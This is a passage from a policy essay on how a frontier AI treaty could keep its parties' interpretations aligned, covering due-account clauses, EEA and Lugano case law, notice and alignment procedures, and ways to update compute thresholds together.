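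The strongest type of clause sends questions of interpretation to one side's court. The EU and Switzerland agreed on such a clause in a package of treaties, known in Switzerland as Bilaterals III, that covers areas such as air transport and electricity. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, they can take it to a joint arbitral tribunal. According to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026), a tribunal that needs an interpretation of EU law must ask the Court of Justice. The court's interpretation binds the tribunal, but the tribunal itself decides whether Switzerland broke the rule.

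The Swiss clause is not in force. Switzerland and the EU signed the agreements on 2 March 2026, and the European Parliament approved them on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions. The EU's member governments still have to conclude them in the Council. Swiss voters must also approve the package before it takes effect, according to OTS's *Lopatka* (2026), a press release from the largest group in the European Parliament. When the European Parliament voted, Swiss parliamentary committees were still arguing over whether a majority of the cantons had to approve it too.

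### Finding and comparing the rulings

Judges can only take account of foreign rulings that they can find. Protocol 2 of the Lugano Convention therefore requires the European Commission to set up a public system of important judgments with abstracts. The convention took effect for the EU in January 2010, but the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Lugano Convention 2007* still describes the system as under development. Until it exists, the EU's Court of Justice runs an older exchange under the protocol, but that exchange has never been complete because it has relied on national authorities to send in their judgments.

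Officials can also review the case law together. Under the 1988 Lugano Convention, a standing committee met every year to check whether national courts were taking due account of each other's decisions. The 2007 convention that replaced it has a smaller committee, on which EU member states no longer sit, and moves the discussion of case law to meetings of experts.

The EEA has a more formal procedure. Article 105 of the EEA Agreement requires the joint committee to constantly review the case law of the EU court and the EFTA Court. If a party brings a difference in the two courts' case law to the committee, the committee has two months to restore a common reading. After that, Article 111 allows a party to treat the difference as a dispute. Three months into the dispute, the parties involved can agree to ask the EU court for a ruling. If after six months they have neither settled the dispute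 nor asked for a ruling, a party can take safeguard measures or begin a process that may suspend the affected part of the agreement.

The EEA joint committee cannot overrule the EU's Court of Justice, because Protocol 48 prevents the committee's decisions from affecting that court's case law. So in practice the EFTA side has to make most of the adjustments. An AI treaty between countries of roughly equal power would need a different arrangement, since none would agree in advance that its own court must defer to another's.

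National courts can also ask for guidance on a rule's meaning before they decide a case. A Norwegian judge who is unsure about an EEA rule can ask the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion, and governments, the Surveillance Authority and the European Commission can submit written observations. The opinion does not bind the judge.

### Do courts follow each other?

Most of the Lugano cases suggest that courts follow another court's rulings even when nobody can force them to. *13th Report on National Case Law Relating to the Lugano Conventions* (Borrás, Neophytou and Pocar, 2012) lists seventeen decisions, mainly under the 1988 convention, and compares most of them with the EU court's rulings on nearly identical rules. In one, a Norwegian company sued its former chair and sole shareholder, who lived in Sweden, to recover money it had unlawfully paid him. The company argued that the claim was a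 tort, a civil wrong outside contract, which Norwegian courts could hear if the harm occurred in Norway. Norway's Supreme Court relied on two EU rulings to hold that a claim to reverse a payment is not a tort, although no EU institution could have forced it to follow them. It let the case continue in Norway on a different ground.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed the EU court even where the convention's wording did not require it. The 1988 text let a claimant sue several defendants together in the country where one of them lived, and it did not mention any link between the claims. The EU court had required a close connection between the claims under the equivalent EU rules, and the German judges applied the same test to defendants living in Switzerland. The 2007 convention includes this test. Negotiators can make a shared reading more secure by writing a court's test into the treaty,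 because later judges no longer have to find the ruling and be persuaded by it.

A decision by a court in Düsseldorf fitted less well. An insolvency administrator had claimed money that a company's manager transferred to his wife and father-in-law, who lived in Switzerland. The court accepted jurisdiction under the rules for both contracts and torts. Borrás and colleagues doubted both grounds, because the administrator had no contract with the relatives and was not claiming compensation for a wrong.

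These cases cannot show that the clause led the courts to agree. Judges may have followed the EU rulings simply because they found them persuasive, and they had little reason to resist on technical questions about where to sue.

The convention caused more trouble when the case was politically important. In 2008 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court indicated that Swiss courts would not recognise a future Belgian judgment about the collapse of the airline Sabena, in which Swissair's parent company had held a large stake. Belgium took Switzerland to the International Court of Justice in 2009 and dropped the case in 2011, after Switzerland explained that the remark did not bind its courts. Borrás and colleagues chose not to comment on the Swiss decision because diplomatic talks might still be going on, so joint review did not cover the ruling for which the parties most needed it.

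In the EEA, the EFTA Court and the EU court read the same trademark directive differently for ten years. Mag Instrument had tried to use its trademark to stop a company from importing genuine Maglite torches into Norway from the United States. In December 1997 the EFTA Court advised that Norway could allow such imports. Seven months later, in *Silhouette*, the EU court held that the directive did not let member states allow them. The EFTA Court changed its position in 2008, when L'Oréal sued over imports of its hair products, and held that the differences between the EEA and the EU did not justify a different reading.

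The due account clause could not prevent this disagreement, because the EFTA Court ruled first and had no EU judgment on the point to follow. The clause did help to end the disagreement. The parties do not appear to have used the Article 105 procedure in the meantime, so importers in Norway and the EU faced opposite rules until another company happened to bring a suitable case. Ten years would be a long time to wait for a common reading of rules on AI models, which companies replace every few months.

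Advisory opinions have failed too. Norway required employers of foreign shipyard workers to pay for travel, food and lodging under a national wage agreement. In 2012 the EFTA Court advised that EEA law allowed this only under a narrow exception. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the requirement the following year and insisted that it had to decide for itself how far to follow the opinion. The opinion was not binding, and domestic wage policy mattered more than a question about jurisdiction.

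### When the same words mean different things

A uniform reading is not always legally correct. The leading example is *Polydor v Harlequin*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1982. Two British businesses had bought Bee Gees records in Portugal, where a licensed company had put them on sale, and imported them into Britain. Polydor held the British rights and sued to stop them.

Polydor would have lost if the records had come from a member state of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The court had already held that copyright owners who sell a product in one member state cannot use their copyright to keep it out of another. Portugal was not yet a member, but its 1972 trade agreement with the Community contained almost the same words on import restrictions as the Community's founding treaty. The importers argued that the court should therefore reach the same result.

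The Court of Justice disagreed. The founding treaty aimed to merge national markets into one, with common institutions and laws to support it, while the agreement with Portugal aimed only to reduce trade barriers. Polydor could therefore block imports from Portugal that it could not have blocked from France. The Court's reasoning follows the method of Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which makes a treaty's object and purpose part of its meaning.

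European regulators could apply the term "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act to large-scale manipulation of voters. If an AI treaty borrowed the term but its only stated purpose was to prevent mass-casualty events, a tribunal could apply *Polydor* and read the term as excluding manipulation. Drafters who want the European meaning would have to say so expressly, and those who don't should use a different term.

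Governments also object to following foreign courts because it limits their sovereignty. Voters cannot remove foreign judges, and their parliament cannot correct a ruling by amending the law. Opponents in the Swiss Senate argued that Bilaterals III would place Switzerland under the EU's jurisdiction, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, and the right-wing Swiss People's Party calls it a "treaty of submission". The Senate still voted 29 to 15 to proceed. Many of the objections in Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package* (2026) are about adopting future EU legislation. That is a separate but related problem, because a court can change what an adopted rule requires.

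The best reply is that Switzerland would consult the EU court only about EU rules, which it accepts in exchange for access to the EU's market. The tribunal would still judge Switzerland's conduct, and Switzerland could leave the agreement. This reply works less well for frontier AI because a newly negotiated treaty would not be one party's law. No party's court would have an obvious claim to final authority to interpret it, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving that authority to the other's court. A mutual duty to take due account of each other's court decisions is more realistic for them, although Chinese courts publish selectively and the EU's experience with such a duty comes from countries with broadly similar legal systems.

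The EU's own court has objected even more firmly to outside judges. The first draft of the EEA Agreement created a joint court with judges from both the EU court and the EFTA states. In Opinion 1/91, from December 1991, the Court of Justice found this incompatible with the Community's founding treaty. The joint court would have interpreted rules copied from Community law, and its readings would in practice have influenced how the original rules were interpreted. It would also have had to decide when the Community, its member states or both were responsible under the agreement, which is a question about the Community's internal division of powers. The Court of Justice also objected to a plan for it to give EFTA countries' courts answers they could ignore.

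In response, negotiators dropped the joint court, created a separate EFTA Court and added Protocol 48. The Court of Justice approved this version in Opinion 1/92. In Opinion 1/17 (2019), it also accepted a tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, because that tribunal interprets only the agreement and treats EU law as a fact.

An AI treaty could satisfy the EU court in the same way if it had its own definitions and its tribunal never ruled on the meaning of the AI Act. But separate definitions would make it easier for courts to interpret the rules differently, as *Polydor* shows. The EU would probably have to accept some risk of divergence to get a tribunal that other parties could regard as neutral.

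### What changes for a private developer

Polydor, Mag Instrument and L'Oréal were companies whose lawsuits produced rulings that affected every government involved. Frontier developers would have similar opportunities. One could challenge a testing order in the country with the most sympathetic judges, settle the cases it expected to lose, and cite its victory elsewhere under a due account clause. Settlements usually produce no ruling, so the published cases could favour developers even if regulators were right about half of the time.

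An AI agreement could reduce this problem by covering only final judgments and by giving the other parties' regulators a right to submit observations in important cases. Lugano gives a similar right to Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, which can submit their views when a court in an EU country asks the Court of Justice about the convention. The developer's lawsuits would also help, since a company that has to obey two conflicting readings is likely to notice the conflict before either government does.

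The clause has to cover more than rulings on the treaty itself. Article 5 of the EU–UK agreement generally prevents people and companies from relying on the agreement in domestic courts. If an AI treaty had the same rule, judges would mostly interpret the national laws that implement it, and a clause that mentioned only "this Agreement" could miss nearly every relevant case. The Lugano Convention avoids this problem by including decisions on similar provisions in related EU instruments. An AI clause could likewise list each party's implementing laws.

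Courts have said very little about frontier AI duties. Most of the prominent lawsuits against AI developers have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and harm to users, and the New York law and the Illinois audit requirement have yet to take effect. For now, companies learn what the rules mean mainly from regulators. In July 2025, for example, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. That threshold is not in the AI Act itself, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

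A regulator's misreading of the rules can last a long time if nobody challenges it. Norway's welfare agency told people for years that they would lose certain sickness and care benefits if they stayed in other EEA countries. The government admitted in 2019 that this reading conflicted with EEA law. By then Norwegian courts had convicted dozens of people of benefit fraud, and many had gone to prison. Article 6 of the EEA Agreement and the EFTA Court already existed, but prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had all accepted the agency's interpretation. Norway's Supreme Court finally asked the EFTA Court for advice and acquitted one defendant in 2021.

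An AI agreement should require regulators to take account of each other's formal decisions and published guidance. Regulators should be more cautious with voluntary codes of practice, since developers help to shape them and a company may follow a code because it is convenient. A foreign regulator could reasonably treat the EU's Code of Practice as evidence of what the European AI Office accepts, but it should not treat every measure in the code as a treaty duty.

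Regulators could also compare their readings before they decide, as they do under the EU's data protection law. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the authorities issues a binding decision. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. After several other authorities objected, the board required changes in 2021, and the final fine was €225 million.

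This case shows that regulators can settle a disagreement about a private technology company, though the procedure took more than seven months from the draft decision to the fine. The procedure also depends on EU courts that can review the result. Without a shared court, an AI agreement might only be able to adopt the first half of the procedure, in which a regulator circulates its draft and must answer objections. It would need an exception for urgent orders, because a regulator should not have to wait four weeks before stopping a model that is attacking a hospital.

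Confidential decisions are harder to deal with. Suppose a British regulator tells a developer in a private letter that a model with access to a live network does not yet count as deployed. A Japanese regulator who has never seen the letter cannot follow it, but the developer can quote it selectively. If the decision were published without the company's name, readers could often still guess which company was involved, because so few train models at this level. Publishing the full reasons might also reveal how to get around a model's safeguards.

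The regulator could publish its reading of the rule and a short description of the type of case, leaving out trade secrets and security details. It would send the full reasons to the other parties' regulators under a duty of confidence. A deadline for publishing, perhaps 30 days, would discourage it from keeping an awkward decision private. Courts should give little weight to a decision whose reasons remain entirely secret, even if the developer relied on it honestly. That reliance might still be a good reason to reduce a fine.

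### Asking before the work begins

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets researchers, organisations and governments ask an international technical body what the rules mean before anyone acts, whereas courts normally rule afterwards. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, sorts this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit, and answers questions about the boundaries.

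Such advice would be valuable because the line between restricted and permitted research is vague. The draft restricts training methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for highly capable general-purpose systems, but permits research on applications such as drug discovery. A laboratory might develop a training method that needs less computing power for a drug discovery model, then realise that it would also work for a general-purpose one. Under Article VIII, the laboratory could ask about the method without waiting for a prosecution, and get one answer from a body that includes all parties.

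Scher and colleagues compare this role to American control of nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated broad categories of information on nuclear weapons and materials as secret from the start, and let an official commission decide what people could publish. They also prefer numerical limits where possible, such as the 150-kiloton cap in a 1974 American–Soviet treaty on underground nuclear tests, because numbers are harder to interpret in conflicting ways. Even so, the two countries argued for years about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic readings. Two AI regulators could similarly agree on a computing limit but disagree about whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic training data.

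The main weakness of Article VIII is that the same division can both interpret and change the definition of restricted research. The thirty-day emergency power over training thresholds also covers this definition, so a laboratory that asked about a promising method might cause the body to ban it. Some restrictions may need to be made this way, but researchers who expect it will ask fewer questions. The division should have to say whether it is explaining the existing rule or proposing a new one, and no one should be penalized under a new rule for work done before it took effect.

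Article VIII also does not set a deadline for an answer, require the division to publish it, or say whether national authorities must accept it. Each party has its own agency to inform researchers about the restrictions and punish violations, so a laboratory with staff in two countries could receive permission from the technical body and still face penalties in one of them. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, at least at first, so both would be more likely to respect an answer that neither had vetoed, but other parties would not have the same power to block one.

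Customs law partly solves this problem through advance rulings. Under Article 3 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, a trader can ask a country's customs authority how it will classify a product before importing it. The authority must normally answer within a reasonable time, and its ruling then binds it towards that trader for a reasonable period unless the law or the facts change. An AI agreement could give the technical body's answers the same effect in every party. American law would have to provide for this expressly, since *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that courts would not otherwise enforce decisions an international body makes after the treaty is agreed.

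Advance answers would become more important if software also had to apply the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that refuse to take actions that would breach a chosen treaty. It considers the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, as well as special rules and adjudicating bodies for such treaties. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. If developers adopted the idea, they would have to choose a reading of the treaty before releasing an agent, which could then apply that reading thousands of times before any court had considered it.

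Courts would still be necessary, because a technical body can misread a treaty and companies need a way to challenge its answers. A reasonable compromise would be for national courts to take due account of the body's published answers and explain any departure from them. Each departure would go automatically to the joint committee, so governments would learn that their rules had diverged without waiting for another lawsuit.

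## What happens when one country changes its rules?

A legislature can change the law itself, whereas a court that departs from an agreed reading leaves the treaty and the laws behind it unchanged. Suppose two countries agree that a developer must arrange independent tests for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Three years later, one of them raises the threshold in its own law to 10^26, perhaps because its companies complained about the cost. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations now needs a test only in the other country.

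A treaty can require a country to give notice and hear objections before it changes its rules, or require the other country to adopt the same change. It can also let the other country take proportionate countermeasures, or let the two countries update the number in the rule together.

### Warning the other side first

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), has a heavily used notice procedure. Article 2.9 applies when a government plans a technical regulation that may significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has no relevant standard to follow. The government must publish a notice and, while it can still change the draft, tell other members through the WTO's secretariat which products the regulation would cover and why. It must give the text to any member that asks, allow reasonable time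 for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account. The committee that oversees the agreement recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

Under Article 2.12, the government must also leave a reasonable interval between publishing the final rule and applying it. WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this normally means at least six months.

Members now send more than 4,000 notifications a year under the agreement, and very few lead to a formal dispute. Governments rarely explain which comment led to which amendment, so it is hard to tell how often comments change a rule. The procedure also has little force against a government that ignores it. In June 2009 the United States passed a ban on most flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes from Indonesia, which took effect three months later. A WTO panel found that the United States had neither notified other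 members properly nor left enough time before the ban began. The Appellate Body upheld the finding on timing in 2012. The two countries settled in 2014, and the ban remained.

The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act through this system in 2021. But the agreement covers goods, and a developer that sells access to a model over the internet is arguably providing a service. The WTO's agreement on services only requires governments to report new laws after introducing them. A frontier AI agreement would therefore need its own notice clause, which should cover executive orders and regulators' guidance as well as statutes.

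In the threshold example, such a clause would give the second country a few months to object or prepare. The first country could still raise its threshold afterwards.

### Adopting the other side's changes

Dynamic alignment obliges one party to keep adopting the other's rules as they change. The EEA has used it since 1994. Under Article 102 of the EEA Agreement, the joint committee must add relevant new EU laws to the agreement's annexes quickly enough for them to apply throughout the EEA at the same time. If the parties cannot agree on an addition, they look for another solution, such as accepting that existing Norwegian law achieves the same result. They have until six months after the matter reached the committee or until the law takes effect in the EU, whichever is later.

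If they miss that deadline, Article 102 treats the affected part of the annex as provisionally suspended unless the committee decides otherwise. The suspension begins six months later, but never before the EU applies the new law. People and companies keep rights they have acquired. Limiting suspension to the affected part makes the threat more credible, because the EU could respond to a dispute over postal services without cutting off trade in fish.

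The EU has never let a suspension take effect. It raised the possibility of one when Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway resisted a directive on the free movement of EU citizens. The committee adopted the directive in December 2007, about 20 months after EU members had to apply it. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would refuse a directive opening up postal services, but a new government dropped the refusal two years later.

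Article 102 has been less successful at preventing delays. For years, the committee has had a backlog of hundreds of laws that apply in the EU but not yet in its three EEA partners. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in those countries in July 2018, only eight weeks late. The regulations that created the EU's financial supervisors took effect in the EU in 2011, but the committee did not add them to the EEA Agreement until September 2016. Norway and Iceland have constitutional limits on giving power to bodies they do not belong to. The eventual compromise let the EFTA Surveillance Authority issue the binding decisions, using drafts from the EU's supervisors.

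An AI agreement could run into the same problem if it gave the European AI Office authority over developers in non-member countries. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the joint committee had not added it to the EEA Agreement by late 2025.

Britain rejected dynamic alignment when it negotiated its post-Brexit trade deal, but has now accepted it for food and carbon trading. In *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*, Peers (2026) describes the agreements announced at the November 2026 summit as a modest, partial reversal of Brexit. He notes that the food agreement took just over a year to negotiate, although some had predicted many years. Britain and the EU will apply the same food rules at the same time from 1 March 2028, according to News Anyway's *UK and EU agree food trade deal to scrap export certificates* (2026). Defra, Britain's food and farming department, had earlier given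 mid-2027 as the target in its guidance for businesses, *UK-EU SPS Agreement*.

Most of the rules will come from the EU. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025) described the task as bringing the EU's evolving legislation into British law. Disagreement over Britain's influence on that legislation almost caused the deal to fail, according to The Irish Times' *What’s in the EU-UK reset deal?* (2026). Britain wanted to take part in committees while the EU drafted its laws. Instead, it was invited "in principle" to observe meetings on implementing them, and it can also be invited to meetings on emergencies such as outbreaks of animal disease. It cannot vote in either kind of meeting. The Cabinet Office's *'Cutting Costs' Bill to make doing business with Europe cheaper and easier* nevertheless calls the result "legally binding decision-shaping rights".

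Parliament's role is also limited. The government introduced the bill on 26 November 2026 and promised formal scrutiny of new EU rules. But Eastern Eye's *What is the law proposed by Starmer on EU rules?* reports that it had planned to adopt them through secondary legislation, which MPs usually cannot amend and often do not vote on. The Conservative spokesman Andrew Griffith complained that Parliament would be "reduced to a spectator". Legislators would probably make the same complaint if they had to accept a foreign threshold for AI training in the same way.

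A country that legislates first can still lose its own rules when it aligns with a partner. England created a legal framework for precision-bred crops in November 2025, before the EU had one. According to the UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked the government to seek an exemption so that growers would keep the benefit of moving first. Growers received only a delay. News Anyway reports that the English framework ends in July 2028, when the EU's takes effect, and that growers can market products under it until October 2029. Similarly, a country with a better test for dangerous AI capabilities might have to replace it with its partner's version.

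Alignment can also annoy other trading partners. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a trade expert warned a House of Lords inquiry that the United States was likely to act against the cost to its farmers of British alignment with EU rules, and that its latest report on trade barriers already mentioned this alignment. A country that promised to follow the AI Act might come under similar pressure from Washington, since most of the affected developers would be American and would have their government's attention.

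The British agreements do not yet show whether alignment works when one side dislikes a rule change. The food agreement has not started, and Defra considers much of the existing divergence minor. The carbon agreement, also due in 2028, depends on a separate deal on university tuition fees. ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, describes a dispute procedure much like the Swiss one.

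For frontier AI, the main weakness of alignment is that a country has to copy bad changes as well as good ones. In the example, the second country would have to raise its threshold to 10^26 too, or risk losing the part of the agreement on testing. If it raised the threshold, fewer models would receive an independent test. The treaty should therefore set a minimum standard that neither party can lower alone, and use alignment only for rules above it. Even then, alignment mainly suits countries that expect to follow someone else's rules. A small state with large data centres but no frontier developer might accept it, but the United States and China would not accept it from each other.

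### Taking countermeasures

Instead of agreeing to align their rules, the EU and Britain gave each other a right to retaliate. Under Article 411 of their trade agreement, either side may take rebalancing measures, such as restoring a tariff on the products concerned, if significant divergence in labour, social, environmental or climate protection, or in subsidy control, materially affects trade or investment between them. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the side taking them needs reliable evidence, not just a concern that its companies might suffer one day.

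The complaining side notifies the other of its planned measures, and consultations end within 14 days. The complaining side can act five days after consultations end, unless the other side has asked for an arbitration tribunal by then. The tribunal has 30 days from its establishment to decide whether the measures meet the conditions. If it misses that deadline, the complaining side can act three days later, and the other side can take proportionate countermeasures until the tribunal rules. Either side can also ask for a wider review of the trade chapters, but no sooner than four years after the agreement took effect.

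Neither side is known to have used Article 411. One reason may be that Britain has diverged less than many people expected. *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker* (Reland, 2025) lists food, carbon trading, energy and several other areas under alignment for late 2024 to mid-2025. It is also hard to prove that a change in the law caused a loss of trade. The clause may have deterred some changes, but nobody can observe the laws a government decided not to pass.

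Rebalancing fits AI safety less well than trade. If one country drops its tests and its developers save $50 million, a tariff could cancel their commercial advantage, but it would not make the untested models safer. A useful countermeasure has to reduce the risk. The stricter country could require its own test before those models enter its market or run in its data centres. It should also be able to act on evidence of increased risk, because having to show trade losses first would delay action until the models were already on sale.

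A countermeasure of this kind would also affect companies that had nothing to do with the change. If a foreign developer kept testing its models voluntarily, the stricter country should let it prove that and avoid the extra burden.

### Updating the number together

Sometimes both countries agree that the number is out of date. A compute threshold is only a rough substitute for what a model can do, and better training methods make it less accurate. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. In 2024, researchers including several from Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a threshold T_0 would have to fall over t months to

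T(t) = T_0 × 2^(−t/8)

to keep catching models of the same ability. After two years, a limit of 10^24 operations would need to be about 1.25 × 10^23. If it stayed at 10^24, developers could legally train models that would have needed about 8 × 10^24 operations when the treaty began. Restrictions on research could slow this trend, and the estimate is uncertain, but the treaty still needs a way to change the figure quickly.

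Ordinary treaty amendments are slow because each country has to ratify them. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. An AI treaty could therefore end up with different thresholds for countries that had and had not ratified an amendment.

The Montreal Protocol allows some of its rules to change without ratification. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the timetable for reducing chemicals that the protocol already covers. A party's proposal must reach the others at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes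 effect six months after formal notification.

Parties have used this procedure repeatedly since 1990 and have always reached consensus. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. To control a new group of chemicals, HFCs, the parties had to use an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and the United States ratified it six years later.

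An AI treaty could make the same distinction, letting the parties adjust a compute threshold by vote but requiring an amendment to regulate something new, such as the sale of robots. For ozone, the US Clean Air Act already provides a way around *NRDC v. EPA* by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable for a chemical if the Montreal Protocol's becomes faster.

The comparison with ozone has limits. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest had begun developing substitutes before governments agreed on a complete phase-out. Frontier developers have no substitute for computing power, so their governments might vote against a lower threshold more often than governments voted against faster CFC cuts.

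Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to fewer parties. Under Article III of their draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and the United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, can each veto them. Article XIV instead allows the technical body to "change specific definitions" subject to the same veto. If the council is deadlocked or inattentive, a new threshold would take effect if the technical body can make the change itself, but not if it needs the council's approval. A final treaty would have to choose between the two procedures. It should probably let the technical body lower a threshold unless vetoed but require the council's approval to raise one, because mistakenly raising the threshold could be much harder to reverse.

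The draft gives countries outside the executive council little control. An amendment to the main text takes effect when the council agrees, and the other parties can only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. This makes updates faster than under the Montreal voting rule, but it is less fair, since Britain or India could be bound by a training ban it never voted on.

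Some domestic laws set their own procedures for updates. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). Under California's SB 53, a state agency recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. The European and Californian thresholds could therefore diverge further even if officials in both places agreed on the right number.

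The table applies the eight-month estimate to each procedure. The last column shows how much more computing power developers would have needed at the start of the delay to match the models they could train under the old limit by the end.

| Procedure | Who decides | Delay | Equivalent increase in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Each country ratifies | 6 years (Kigali, United States) | About 500 times |
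| Montreal adjustment | The parties, by two-thirds vote if necessary | About 1 year | 2.8 times |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 months after adoption | 1.3 times |
| Emergency change (Scher and colleagues) | Head of the technical body, for 30 days | None | None |

A workable compromise would be to let the technical body move the threshold within a range fixed in the treaty, say between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and to require a vote of all parties for any change outside it. The body could base its proposals on tests of real models. Article XIII of the draft already allows it to require such tests for models trained within the limits, without giving the other parties access to those models. However, a developer planning a year-long training run would not know which threshold would apply at the end. The treaty could reduce this uncertainty by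 letting already approved runs continue unless monitoring found a specific danger.

### A framework now, protocols later

States could also sign a broad treaty first and set most numbers later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, call this a framework convention. It starts with general duties and procedures, which later protocols make precise. The alternative is a series of separate treaties on individual problems, with no common institution to develop them. A framework can cover problems that nobody foresaw at the first signing, and governments that disagree about training limits can still start meeting and exchanging information. The main benefit for regulatory divergence is that countries would already have a forum for consultation when one of them wanted to change its law.

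Ozone is again the best precedent. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer gave governments a basis for negotiating the Montreal Protocol two years later, although it did not limit any chemicals itself. The climate convention is a less encouraging example. Governments adopted it in 1992, and in 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

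Critics object that a framework postpones the hard obligations. A government can take credit for joining and then refuse the protocol that would restrain its companies. The objection is serious for AI, since even the two years between the ozone treaties would allow three halvings at the rate above. Evidence from trade agreements also suggests that governments agree on topics more readily than on duties. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examined AI-related clauses in 16 agreements involving 50 countries and found that coverage converged faster than legal depth. Rules on cross-border data flows were often binding, while those on open government data and domestic data infrastructure were weak and scattered. The study concerns data policy, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on frontier models.

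Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid treaty that has a wide scope but also sets specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. For frontier AI, plausible early obligations include incident reporting and written safety frameworks, at least among Western governments. The first treaty should also include the procedure for adjusting thresholds, because countries that dislike a later limit would have little reason to accept a fast procedure for imposing it.

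Drafters can make it harder for states to accept only a treaty's easiest obligations. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires each state to accept at least two of its protocols when it joins. An AI convention could require members to accept a protocol on testing, although some governments would then stay out. Losing a few of those governments would be better than letting a country with a frontier developer join without any duty to test, but a convention without the United States or China would achieve little.

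### When the regulated party is a company

These procedures all depend on governments knowing what needs regulating. A frontier AI developer usually finds out first, because it tests a model for months before anyone outside the company can use it. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but a regulator in London or Tokyo has no right to see them, so its government may not know that there is a danger to consult its partners about.

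A reporting clause should therefore make each party require its developers to report serious new capabilities and loss-of-control incidents to a national regulator within, say, 72 hours. The regulator would send a summary to the other parties within another day. Scher and colleagues go further by requiring advance reports on training runs, with access to all the code and data. Early reports will include many false alarms, and small regulators could struggle to sort through them. Developers might also test less thoroughly to have less to report, so the clause needs a minimum testing duty alongside it.

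Reports and notices can reveal trade secrets. Suppose a regulator proposes to restrict a training method that cuts the necessary computing power by 90 per cent. Competitors would learn from even a short public notice that the method exists and works. The draft by Scher and colleagues has some safeguards: staff review sensitive data under supervision, the system logs their access, and inspectors may not remove storage devices. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. A French developer could reasonably fear that its methods would reach its American and Chinese rivals.

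A better confidentiality clause would split the notice like a regulator's confidential decision and send the technical evidence only to named officials in each country. Those officials would face criminal penalties for leaking it, similar to the penalties Scher and colleagues cite for staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would weaken public scrutiny, because independent researchers could not check whether the evidence justified the rule.

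Advance notice also gives companies time to act before a rule applies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers had until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before 2 August 2025. Models released after that date had to comply from the start, so a developer could gain up to two years by releasing slightly earlier. The rule was reasonable for models already in use, but a treaty that gave six months' notice of a ban on a dangerous capability would create a much stronger incentive to rush releases.

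A standstill clause could stop this. During a consultation of up to 60 days, the government would not adopt the proposed rule, and developers would not release a model or start a training run that the rule would prohibit. EU members already accept a similar limit on governments. Under a 2015 directive, they must notify the Commission of draft technical rules, including rules for online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. If a government fails to notify the Commission of a rule, national courts must refuse to apply that rule to a company.

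The standstill could be expensive for developers. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips lasted five years, leaving them idle for 60 days would waste roughly $100 million, though the developer could often use them for other work. Competitors in countries outside the treaty could keep developing their models during the standstill. To prevent abuse, a government should not be able to impose a second standstill on the same subject within a year without new evidence. Security fixes should be exempt.

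Article 2.10 of the WTO agreement lets a government skip the usual 60-day notice for urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security, provided that it notifies the others immediately after adopting the rule and still considers their comments. An AI agreement needs a similar exception, but governments that use it should have to give written reasons and set an expiry date, because they will be tempted to call ordinary trade restrictions emergencies. The American directive of June 2026 shows how quickly a national security order can affect users everywhere.

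If an emergency change under the draft by Scher and colleagues lapses after 30 days, the old threshold returns even if the danger remains. The treaty should therefore let each country keep the stricter rule on its own territory after the international change expires. This would create some divergence but would be safer than forcing a country to allow training it considers dangerous.

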